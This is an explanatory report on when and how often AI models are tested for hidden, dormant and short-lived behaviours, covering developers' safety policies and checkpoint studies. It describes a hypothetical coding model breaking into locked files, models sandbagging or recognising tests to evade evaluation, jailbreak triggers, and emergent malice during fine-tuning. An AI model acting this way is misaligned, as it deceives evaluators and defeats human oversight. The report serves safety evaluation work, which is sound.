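# When to Test AI Models for Hidden, Conditional and Short-Lived Behaviours

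## How a test can miss a behaviour

A language model is a computer program that produces text, code or commands to other software, using patterns learned from very large amounts of text. Its developers do not program each ability individually, so they discover much of what it does by trying it out. In an evaluation, testers give the model a set of questions or tasks, record what it produces and score the results by a fixed rule. Developers use the scores when deciding whether to release a model and with which safeguards, and regulators have started to rely on them too.

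A test may find nothing wrong because it was run at the wrong time or under the wrong conditions. An ability may appear late in training. Other behaviours may last for a few weeks of training and then disappear, or appear only when a request contains a certain phrase.

### What an evaluation measures

Many of the available metrics for AI safety are proxies, according to an explainer on safety evaluations by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. For example, exam questions about hacking stand in for hacking itself. The same model can also score differently depending on how it is tested. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) lists four factors besides the model that affect the score: how the testers try to draw the behaviour out, the scoring rule, the kind of harm they have in mind, and how they pick their samples.

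*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separates what a model is able to do from what it is inclined to do. A capability is what a model can do when it is well prompted, equipped and trying, while a propensity is what it tends to do when left to choose. A capability test therefore gives the model clear instructions, good tools and perhaps several attempts, and records its best result. A propensity test has to leave the choice open and count how often the model goes each way. According to CSET, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes developers look at both as sources of risk.

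The two also need different mathematics. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from the standard curve of exam theory, in which the chance of success on a task is

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the steepness of the curve, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little, so they give each task a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$ and multiply two such curves:

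$$P \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

A model is likely to succeed at a task only if the strength of its tendency falls between a lower and an upper limit. In one example, a model that likes red must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue one 101, even a slight liking for red is enough to make it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds 200, only a strong liking will. A tester who used only the 100 and 200 dollar pots would therefore pass a mildly biased model. Researchers are still developing tests of this kind, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to further traits.

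### A model's life, and where the tests fall

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides model development into stages. After collecting and cleaning data, developers run pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, which takes weeks or months and produces a base model with broad knowledge. During training they save checkpoints, each a copy of the model at one moment.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Much of it is fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. During this stage, developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. They then connect the model to tools, filters and a user interface.

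The developer's own staff and systems often start using the model before the public can, a stage called internal deployment. The developer then releases the model and keeps changing it with more fine-tuning or new tools. Eventually the developer withdraws the model from service, but nobody can recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it up) are free to download.

A test point is a moment in a model's life when someone runs evaluations. Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluations on weaker predecessors before a big training run, at regular intervals during the run, and before internal use, release and risky updates. In practice, test points are less spread out. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes testing before release as the dominant approach. In a framework quoted by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer promises only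 to "typically repeat evaluations as a frontier AI nears or completes training". The reviewers gave the framework 0% for evaluation frequency because it names no interval in either computing power or time.

Outside testers get only a small part of even that period. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that testers often have 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model in 2026, but under the standard it follows, at least 20 are often necessary. One way around this limit is to use an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026.

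### One clean result, six causes

A company is training a hypothetical model, Wren, to write software. In March, when post-training is almost over, testers give Wren 500 programming tasks. Each task includes a locked file that would make the work easier and a security flaw that a skilled programmer could use to open the file. The testers record no cases of Wren breaking in without permission.

A count of zero break-ins may mean that Wren never breaks in, but there are six other possible explanations. Depending on which applies, the remedy is to test on another date, run more trials, test under another condition or use more elicitation.

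The behaviour may not have appeared yet. Wren cannot exploit the flaw in March, so even a sound test would not find the behaviour then. It learns how in April, during a further round of reinforcement learning that rewards finished tasks. The company needs to test again after such changes, whether they happen before or after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), so repeating an old benchmark would have missed the change.

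A test can also miss a transient behaviour, one present for a limited time, for example in some checkpoints but not in the final model. Suppose Wren broke into one file in ten in January, and training in February stopped it. A test in March would miss the behaviour, though staff may have been using the January copy on the company's own systems. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that with a powerful enough model, training and internal use could themselves end in loss of control before any final test. The February training may also have made the habit harder to see without removing it. Shevlane and colleagues warned that results from the end of a long development process will probably reveal little about the base model, especially after fine-tuning for safety. The remedy is to test earlier or, by March, to test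 the earlier checkpoints if the company kept them.

A behaviour is dormant if a model has acquired it but shows it only under a certain condition, called its trigger. For example, Wren might break in only when the instructions mention a deadline, and none of the 500 tasks mentions one. Ten thousand more tasks without deadlines wouldn't reveal the behaviour either, so Wren needs a test under another condition. Real triggers can look trivial. Researchers have got round safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense, or in a language that was scarce in the training data. Dormant behaviours are hard to find because testers have no list of triggers to try. Researchers practise the search on model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a flaw, so that they can check whether a method finds it.

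The fourth cause is plain bad luck with numbers. A buyer who brakes ten times on a test drive will probably not meet a fault that strikes once in a thousand stops. If Wren breaks in with probability $p$ on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ tasks is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A test's sensitivity is the chance that it detects a behaviour that is present when the test is run. If Wren breaks into a file once per 100 tasks on average, a test of 500 tasks has a sensitivity above 99%. If it does so once per 2,000 tasks, the sensitivity falls to about 22%, so the testers would see no break-ins nearly four times out of five. They would need about 6,000 tasks to reach 95%. At that lower break-in rate, a released Wren that handles a million tasks a day would still break into about 500 files daily.

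Kaur uses the same arithmetic to measure how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. If the dispute is whether a model does harm once in 100 prompts or once in 200, a clean run of 520 prompts cuts the odds on the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the dispute is between once in 1,000 and once in 2,000, the same run multiplies those odds by 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. Clean results are therefore good evidence about common faults but very weak evidence about rare ones. More trials help, but the budget limits how many can be run. The calculation also assumes that trials are roughly independent, and 500 light rewordings of one task count for far fewer than 500 independent trials.

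Testers miss even a common behaviour if they elicit it poorly. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full capability, through prompting, tools, computing time or fine-tuning. Wren's testers gave it no debugging tools and stopped each attempt after ten minutes, but a customer later gave it the tools and a whole night. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows and what the model could do with better elicitation. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises the EU code as requiring elicitation methods at least as good as the state of the art.

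A model can sometimes do far more than a test elicits. On CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a common class of memory errors in software. The Project Naptime researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, without retraining it. Barnett and Thiergart report that it then exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it had several. *Frontier Lag* (2026) sensibly concludes that a claim about what a model can do is a claim about a test set-up unless it comes with an account of how the testers elicited the behaviour. More elicitation can also reduce the number of trials needed. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If a procedure brings out the harm in 90% of runs on a dangerous model and 10% on a safe one, a single clean run, in which the harm does not appear, gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark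 aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm.

Finally, Wren may have held back because 500 small, neat tasks, each with a tempting locked file, look like a test. In that case, Wren can exploit the flaw and would do so on a customer's machine. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test, as Wren would have done if the testers had asked it outright to break in and it had failed on purpose. Experiments have produced sandbagging, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now tell tests from real use more often than a year earlier.

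More trials do little when a model recognises that it is being tested or sandbags (deliberately underperforms), because one decision to behave well can determine all 500 answers. Evaluators can address test awareness by using a test that the model cannot tell from ordinary work. Sandbagging calls for more elicitation, especially fine-tuning, to bring out the hidden ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that fine-tuning might work where people can supply examples of the skill, but doubt it would work for skills that no human has, because there would be no examples to train on.

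A result of zero looks the same whichever of the six causes produced it. If a company responds to doubts about Wren by running another 5,000 tasks of the same kind, it addresses only one of those causes.

### The two premises behind the reassurance

People who are reassured by a clean test result usually rely on two premises, which Barnett and Thiergart spell out. The first is that if a model does not show a capability in testing, it probably cannot do harm with it. The second is that testers will see a milder version of a dangerous capability before the dangerous one arrives. Both premises can be tested by experiment, and later sections review the evidence on each.

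Tests establish only the minimum a model can do. A model that fails to open a locked file, for example, may need only better tools. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on capability, though they allow an exception in principle for misuse by people. If the evaluators are better at eliciting abilities than any attacker, attackers will not find an ability that the evaluators missed. This requires the developer to keep the weights from being stolen, and it fails once anyone can download them. The exception also does not cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

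*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that the problem is manageable if decision-makers treat results as lower bounds and keep conservative margins. This is reasonable advice, but they still have to choose the margin, and a jump from 5% to 71% on an unchanged model suggests that a margin that looks safe could be far too small.

The second premise also depends on margins. Developers set a safety buffer between the capability level that triggers an alarm and the level that is dangerous, so that they have time to act. A model can cross the whole buffer between two tests, and more frequent testing would help with that. But the precursor and the dangerous capability can also appear together, for instance when a new elicitation method improves both at once, and then no testing schedule would give a warning. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart,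 2024) proposes that regulators make developers state and defend such assumptions, and halt development where they cannot. Most developers would find this rule hard to meet, since the paper also says that many of the assumptions currently have no good justification.

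## Choosing the events and dates that call for a test

A milder version of a dangerous capability serves as a warning only if someone tests the model while it is still at that stage, so developers decide in advance which events or dates will call for a test. Some test on a schedule. Others test when the computing power used to train a model reaches a certain multiple of that used for the last model they tested, when a quick test shows a jump in performance, or when more people or software are about to get access to the model. Most combine several of these rules.

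### What developers and laws require

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, which describe how the companies will test their most capable models for severe risks and respond to the results. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023 and compares the twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All but those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA cover the timing or frequency of evaluations.

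The table below uses METR's extracts for everything except Anthropic's current rule, which comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic's older rule relied on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. A developer that uses three times as much computing power, with algorithms three times as efficient, increases effective compute ninefold.

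| Developer or law | Events that call for an assessment | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025 to February 2026) | A model reaches four times the effective compute of the last one fully assessed | Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation gains |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (from July 2026) | Release of a model significantly more capable than any already analysed; a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | A Risk Report every three to six months |
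| OpenAI, version 2 | Every frontier model planned for release; internal agents that substantially extend the frontier; major changes in how people can use a model; small updates with unexpectedly large gains | None |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | First release of a new frontier model; later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | None |
| Microsoft | During pre-training, after it, and before deployment | Six months |
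| Naver | A sixfold increase in performance | Three months |
| Amazon | During training, before deployment, and before major updates to deployed models | None |
| Meta | A first checkpoint, with more tests if it performs well enough | None |
| EU Code of Practice, Measures 1.2 and 7.6 | Before a model goes on the market; when the developer has grounds to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds | An updated report every six months for a developer's most capable models |
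| California's SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Summaries of internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

METR's extracts date from December 2025, and developers revise these documents often. Anthropic put five versions into effect between February and July 2026. Anyone basing a decision on one of the other rows should check the current text.

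Several of the intervals apply to reports rather than tests. Under its older rule, Anthropic ran a short preliminary assessment of each model, followed by a comprehensive one if the model had passed either limit. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal model whose risks significantly exceed those it has already reported. Each report describes the models as they stood on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication.

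A new model can therefore be in internal use for about seven months before it appears in a scheduled report. This would happen if Anthropic started using the model the day after a coverage date, published the report for that date 30 days later, and published the next report the full six months after that. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. That may shorten the wait, but the 30 days start when Anthropic makes the determination, not when staff first use the model.

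A model can be in heavy internal use before its public release. The August 2026 report covered an unreleased model called Model 2, which researchers were already using to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). A rule tied only to public release would not yet have required any assessment of Model 2.

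SB 53 also requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. That clause leaves the developer to decide, in its own framework, how often to carry out such assessments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. A regulator could easily show that a company had missed a quarterly test, but would struggle to show that Amazon had broken its promise to evaluate models "on an ongoing basis".

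The EU code has the most useful structure of the ten because it separates light tests from full assessments. Companies that sign it run light tests, such as automated ones, throughout a model's life. They choose when to run them based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power the model uses when answering, or the tools and permissions it has. They run a full assessment before the model goes on the market and whenever the conditions in the table apply. The code's weakness is that companies also choose how far apart the light tests are.

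### How compute, calendar and access rules fail

Models usually become more capable as developers train them with more computing power. A company knows how much computing power it plans to use before it knows what the model will be able to do, so it can schedule a test under a compute rule before training starts.

But some gains need almost no training. Project Naptime made GPT-4 Turbo better at hacking without retraining it, so a compute rule would not have triggered a new test. Anthropic added the six-month limit to its older rule to cover such gains, because it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning and better elicitation.

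A compute rule must also define the quantity whose growth triggers a test. Naver tests early when "performance" has increased sixfold, and suggests computing power as an indicator. A sixfold rise in computing power is common in AI development, but a model that scores 20% on a test can't improve its score sixfold, because the maximum is 100%.

Calendar rules catch gradual gains that nobody records as an event, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has followed them. Their main fault is that the interval stays the same however fast models improve. A deadline can also make the test worse. Anthropic's first policy set an interval of three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round three days late, and that the extra days let its teams improve their elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

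The concern about quality was justified, since the same review found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic did give one for this change, but the change doubled how long a model could develop unobserved.

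Under an access rule, a developer tests before more people or software can use a model, or before the model gets new tools. OpenAI's examples include letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. Because the developer decides when to widen access, it can always test first.

Anthropic adopted a related measure in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company will wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The wait is meant to slow the process by which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, but it also leaves a little time for testing. Fourteen days contain ten working days, half of the 20 often needed under the standard SecureBio follows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60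 to 90 days in the same announcement.

Amodei also wants a law that would move the test earlier. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes a proposal that would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. An assessment before training would have to rely on weaker predecessors and forecasts, because the new model would not exist yet.

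Access rules fail when access widens in small steps, none of which looks significant alone. They also miss changes that happen while access stays the same. Wren's extra round of reinforcement learning in April changed what the model could do but not who used it. Outsiders can also extend what an unchanged model can do, for example by building a better hacking tool that customers connect to it.

### Waiting for a measured jump

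Many developers use tests that need few resources to decide when to run more demanding ones. Google DeepMind uses automated benchmarks, among other evaluations, to look for meaningful new capabilities. Microsoft runs a "leading indicator assessment", then a deeper one if the model shows frontier capabilities.

Magic, a company that develops coding models, promised to introduce a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations once its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if it scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have definitively placed below that threshold.

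There is a good case for reserving full assessments for certain updates. A full assessment can take weeks of expert time, and most small updates change very little. A developer that fully assessed every update would have less time for the ones that matter.

The objection is that by the time anyone notices a jump, it may be too late to prepare for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that AI capabilities can improve rapidly and unpredictably, potentially before adequate safeguards exist, and argues that thresholds therefore need safety margins. This warning applies especially to a jump rule, because the developer starts its full assessment only after the jump and must test the model and build safeguards within whatever margin is left. If no margin is left, the assessment can only confirm that the model is already dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists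 as a limitation of its own analysis that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

Developers may also be slow to notice rapid progress. Anthropic told investors in a 2026 share-offering document that it had not always immediately identified a significant acceleration in its model development, and that it might fail to recognise a future one in time, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Companies that sell shares have legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong, so the statement is not evidence of how often this happened or how long the delays were. It also concerns the overall speed of development, not one dangerous skill. But Anthropic did admit to past delays, even though it was looking for such accelerations.

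Some delay is unavoidable in detecting a change in the rate of progress, because nobody can measure a rate until some of the progress has happened. For example, Anthropic's 2026 policy defines one of its thresholds partly as a doubling of the rate of progress, compared with the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

A test that is easy to run may also measure the wrong thing. The models that researchers fine-tuned to sound warmer made more errors with little change in their benchmark scores, so a jump rule based on those benchmarks would not have triggered further testing. G42's presumption has a similar weakness, since two models with equal scores on public biology questions may differ greatly in how well they can guide someone through laboratory work.

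Jump rules can still work if the cheap tests are frequent, measure the dangerous skill itself, and give warning well before that skill reaches a dangerous level. Microsoft partly meets these conditions by repeating its indicator assessment at least every six months, whether or not anyone suspects a change. The faster the capability is growing, the earlier the warning has to come.

### The longest safe gap for a growing capability

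Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold safety buffer in scaling, but Anthropic later disclosed that its evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish that margin. It could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk to be minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had no such multiple in its deployment test, which required a model's capabilities to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

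A simple calculation shows how far away is sufficient. It is original, not taken from a developer's policy, and it needs only five quantities. Suppose a capability doubles every $D$ days, and the dangerous level is $M$ times the level at the last test. After $t$ days the capability has grown by a factor of $2^{t/D}$. It reaches the dangerous level when

$$2^{t/D} = M, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad t = D \log_2 M$$

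The next test starts after a gap of $G$ days and takes $E$ days. If the result is alarming, the developer needs another $R$ days to install safeguards. The safeguards are ready in time only if

$$G + E + R \le D \log_2 M$$

so the longest safe gap is

$$G_{\max} = D \log_2 M - E - R$$

For example, suppose the dangerous level is four times the present one, so $\log_2 M = 2$ and the level must double twice to become dangerous. Suppose also that the test takes 30 days and the safeguards take 60.

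The best-known doubling times are for METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates fall between the two. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires an 80% success rate, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives roughly four months. The table uses doubling times of 207, 120 and 89 days, and compares the result with a rule that allows six months (182 days) between tests.

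| Doubling time | Longest safe gap | Safeguards under a six-month rule | Smallest $M$ at which a six-month rule is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 324 days | Ready 142 days early | 2.5 |
| 120 days | 150 days | Ready 32 days late | 4.8 |
| 89 days | 88 days | Ready 94 days late | 8.3 |

A six-month rule leaves ample time at the slowest pace but fails at the two faster ones. With a doubling time of 89 days, the capability reaches the dangerous level on day 178, four days before the second test begins, and is at about twice that level by the time the safeguards are ready. Even a quarterly test comes about three days too late.

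The last column gives the safety buffer required for a six-month testing interval. If capability doubles every 89 days, a developer using that interval has to raise the alarm when the model is at about an eighth of the dangerous level. Below a certain buffer size, no testing schedule is fast enough. With the same 89-day doubling time, testing and safeguards take just over one doubling, so a developer with $M = 2$ would be too late even if it started the next test immediately.

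Developers can lengthen the safe gap by one day for each day they save on testing or putting safeguards in place. Anthropic's older policy allowed for interim measures, such as blocking some of a model's answers or switching to a less capable model in the dangerous domain, while the company built lasting safeguards. If such measures were adequate and took 5 days instead of 60, the longest safe gap at a doubling time of 89 days would rise from 88 days to 143.

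But 60 days may be too optimistic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. The deadline can also fall before release. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models that reach the capability level it calls Critical. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* points out that merely possessing a hazardous model is a risk if someone could steal its weights.

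Mistakes about the present level matter more. If the last test brought out only half of what the model could do, the real $M$ is 2 instead of 4, and the developer loses one doubling of margin. At a doubling time of 120 days, the longest gap falls from 150 days to 30. Better elicitation after the test uses up the margin in the same way, even if the model hasn't changed.

The formula also shows a limit of compute rules: they bring tests forward when progress speeds up, but people still need the same number of days to run the test and respond. Suppose a developer tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and keeps a sixfold buffer, both figures Anthropic has used. When the next test falls due, only a factor of 1.5 remains. In an illustration in the 2026 policy, effective compute grows ninefold in a year, doubling about every 115 days. At that rate, the developer would have 67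 days for the test and the safeguards together, not the 90 in the example above. If the rate of progress doubled, it would have 34 days.

All of these figures depend on the time horizon, which does not measure danger. A model that can finish a programming task twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful to someone building a weapon, and a dangerous skill may grow faster or slower than the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so even the present level is uncertain for the strongest models. A planner should use a doubling time for the dangerous skill itself where one exists.

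The planner also needs a dangerous level on the same scale, and developers rarely provide one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The planner therefore usually has to set $M$ by judgement, and it makes sense to try several values.

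The doubling time may not stay constant either. In November 2026, The Straits Times reported a finding by METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If the doubling time fell from 120 days to 60, the longest gap in the example would shrink from 150 days to 30, and a doubling time of 45 days would reduce the gap to zero.

The formula assumes smooth growth, so it doesn't work for sudden jumps. If a single training run takes a model from well below the dangerous level to above it, there is no safe number of days to wait. Testing the new model before anyone gets access to it can still prevent some of the harm. The formula therefore gives a maximum time between tests, and the developer still has to test before each change of access, however recent the last test was.

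### The chance of catching a short-lived behaviour

Unlike a growing capability, a transient behaviour may be gone by the time the developer tests for it. Suppose one round of training makes Wren break into locked files, and another round ten days later stops it. The chance of catching the behaviour depends on how long it lasts, how often the developer tests, and how good the tests are at detecting it. This calculation is also original to this report.

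Let the behaviour last $d$ days, let the developer test every $T$ days, and let $s$ be the sensitivity of each test, which depends partly on the number of trials. The behaviour is equally likely to start at any point between two tests. If it lasts no longer than the interval, at most one test can fall within its lifetime, and the chance that one does is $d/T$. That test then has to detect it, so

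$$P = s \times \frac{d}{T} \qquad (d \le T)$$

If the behaviour lasts longer than the interval, several tests may fall within its lifetime. Write $d/T$ as a whole number $k$ plus a fraction $f$. At least $k$ tests are certain to take place while the behaviour is present, and all of them miss it with probability $(1-s)^k$. There is one further test with probability $f$, and it detects the behaviour with probability $s$, so the chance that no further test finds it is $1 - sf$. The chance of catching the behaviour is therefore

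$$P = 1 - (1-s)^k (1 - sf) \qquad (d > T)$$

For Wren's ten-day habit, let each test have a sensitivity of 0.8. Quarterly tests are 91 days apart, so the chance is $0.8 \times 10/91$, or about 9%. With weekly tests, $10/7$ is 1 plus about 0.43, and the chance is

$$1 - 0.2 \times (1 - 0.8 \times 0.43) \approx 0.87$$

| Time between tests | Chance of catching a ten-day behaviour |
|---|---|
| 182 days | 4% |
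| 91 days | 9% |
| 30 days | 27% |
| 14 days | 57% |
| 7 days | 87% |
| 5 days | 96% |

To have an even chance of catching the behaviour, the developer would have to test about every 16 days. The fixed intervals in developers' policies are all much longer.

Better tests cannot make up for long intervals between them. Even a test with a perfect sensitivity of 1 would catch the ten-day behaviour only 11% of the time if the developer ran it quarterly, because usually no test would take place while the behaviour existed. Anthropic doubled its interval from three months to six. This halves the chance of catching any behaviour shorter than the original interval unless sensitivity also doubles, which is impossible if it is already above one half. The extra time for elicitation may well have been worth it for lasting capabilities, but the change probably reduced the chance of catching transient behaviours.

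The assumption that a behaviour starts at a random time can easily fail. Developers often test a model after one phase of training and before the next. If a behaviour tends to appear in the first days of a new phase and lasts ten days, monthly tests at the end of each phase would miss it every time, although the formula gives 27%. Choosing test dates at random would restore the assumption. A developer that knows when a behaviour is likely to appear can do better than the formula predicts by testing then.

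The second formula also assumes that repeated tests are independent, so that a behaviour missed one Monday has the same chance of being found the next. Real tests often reuse the same tasks, and if those tasks never include the behaviour's trigger, every test will miss it. Suppose a sensitivity of 0.8 means that the test always detects four behaviours in five and never detects the fifth. Weekly testing then catches 80% instead of 87%, and daily testing still catches 80%. Changing some of the tasks each time would help more than adding test dates.

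The date of a test is the date of the copy that the testers examine. If a team spends 30 days testing a checkpoint saved on 1 March, the result still describes the model as it was on 1 March. A developer that keeps its checkpoints can therefore fill a gap in the schedule later by testing old ones, though any harm from using those copies will already have happened.

The two calculations call for different kinds of test. A developer with a doubling time of 120 days and a fourfold margin could leave up to 150 days between full assessments, but would need to test about weekly to have a good chance of catching a ten-day behaviour. No team could keep starting a 30-day assessment of each weekly copy for long, so the weekly test would have to be a light, automated one, which the EU code allows, and its sensitivity would probably be lower. Testing more often can make up for this. With a sensitivity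 of 0.4, weekly tests would catch the ten-day behaviour about half the time. Even with a sensitivity of 0.1, they would catch it about 14% of the time, compared with 9% for quarterly tests with a sensitivity of 0.8.

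## Testing checkpoints during training

A developer that saves checkpoints can run a light, automated test on each one while training continues. This is worth doing only if models gain and lose behaviours during training. Several teams have seen this in small experiments, and Anthropic saw something similar while training one of its largest models.

### Abilities that appear and fade

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers had mostly assumed that once a model learned to do this, it would keep the ability. Singh, Chan and colleagues tested this assumption in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), using small transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

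Each training example showed the model eight labelled images of handwritten characters and a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy their label. But every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could also memorise the labels and ignore the eight images. To find out which it was doing, the researchers relabelled two characters at random as 0 and 1, so that memorised labels didn't help and guessing scored 50%.

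Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps (updates of the weights). In-context learning appeared, peaked and then faded, while memorisation slowly took over. The training loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) kept falling, so a developer watching only the loss would have had no sign of the change. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so the ability looked permanent.

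Deeper models did not keep the ability for longer than shallower ones. Training on more kinds of character slowed the fading, and a standard penalty on large weights may have prevented it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the two strategies as competing and cooperating during training. In its experiments, in-context learning lasted when the examples in the prompt matched the item the model had to label. How long a behaviour lasts therefore depends on the training data, so a planner can't assume that a lifespan measured in one training run will hold in the next.

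A model can also lose the ability to solve particular problems while its overall score improves. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 maths problems, some by reinforcement learning and some on worked examples. They saved eight checkpoints from each run and tested them all on the same benchmarks. On average, for about 25% of a benchmark's questions, an earlier checkpoint answered correctly but the last one did not. The share ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%.

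The highest figures are misleading because they come from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. A model that guessed at random at each of eight checkpoints would be right at least once on $1 - 0.75^8$, or about 90%, of the questions. TheoremQA provides better evidence because models must write their own answers, and the share there was still 20% to 22%. Even on TheoremQA, many of the solutions had probably only become less likely. On one competition problem, for example, the success rate varied between 47% and 78% across six checkpoints.

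The effect is still large enough to matter for capability tests. When Li and colleagues spread 64 attempts across eight checkpoints, one model's pass rate on a maths competition was over 19 percentage points higher than when all 64 came from the last checkpoint. They also compared existing fine-tuned models with the models they were built from. One had improved from 42.5% to 56.6% on olympiad problems, yet it failed about 22% of the problems its predecessor had solved. Those failures made up 9.2% of the benchmark. Testers would miss such losses if they kept only the average score.

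### Misaligned behaviour, checkpoint by checkpoint

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In one case, a model fine-tuned on code with security flaws gave answers that expressed a wish to harm people.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tracked how misalignment developed as they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. They did six runs, one on each of the clean, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions of a medical and a mathematical dataset. They saved a checkpoint every two steps, 210 to 281 per run, and had another model score the answers from 0 to 100 for malice and for fabrication.

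In the medical runs with bad data, malice appeared at steps 14 to 16, within the first 3% to 4% of training. By step 20 it had reached 31 in the mild version and 47 in the strong one. Fabrication started rising earlier, at step 2. In the mathematical runs, fabrication rose above 60 while malice stayed close to zero.

Park and colleagues propose using fabrication as an early warning, and say it comes 18 to 22 checkpoints before malice in the medical runs. Their own onset figures suggest a much shorter warning, with fabrication starting at step 2 and malice at steps 14 to 16, only six or seven checkpoints later. In the mathematical runs, the warning would have been a false alarm. They did not test whether acting on the warning helps. The early onset is more useful for planning tests, because a developer that spread ten tests evenly over the medical run would have run the first one after malice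 had appeared.

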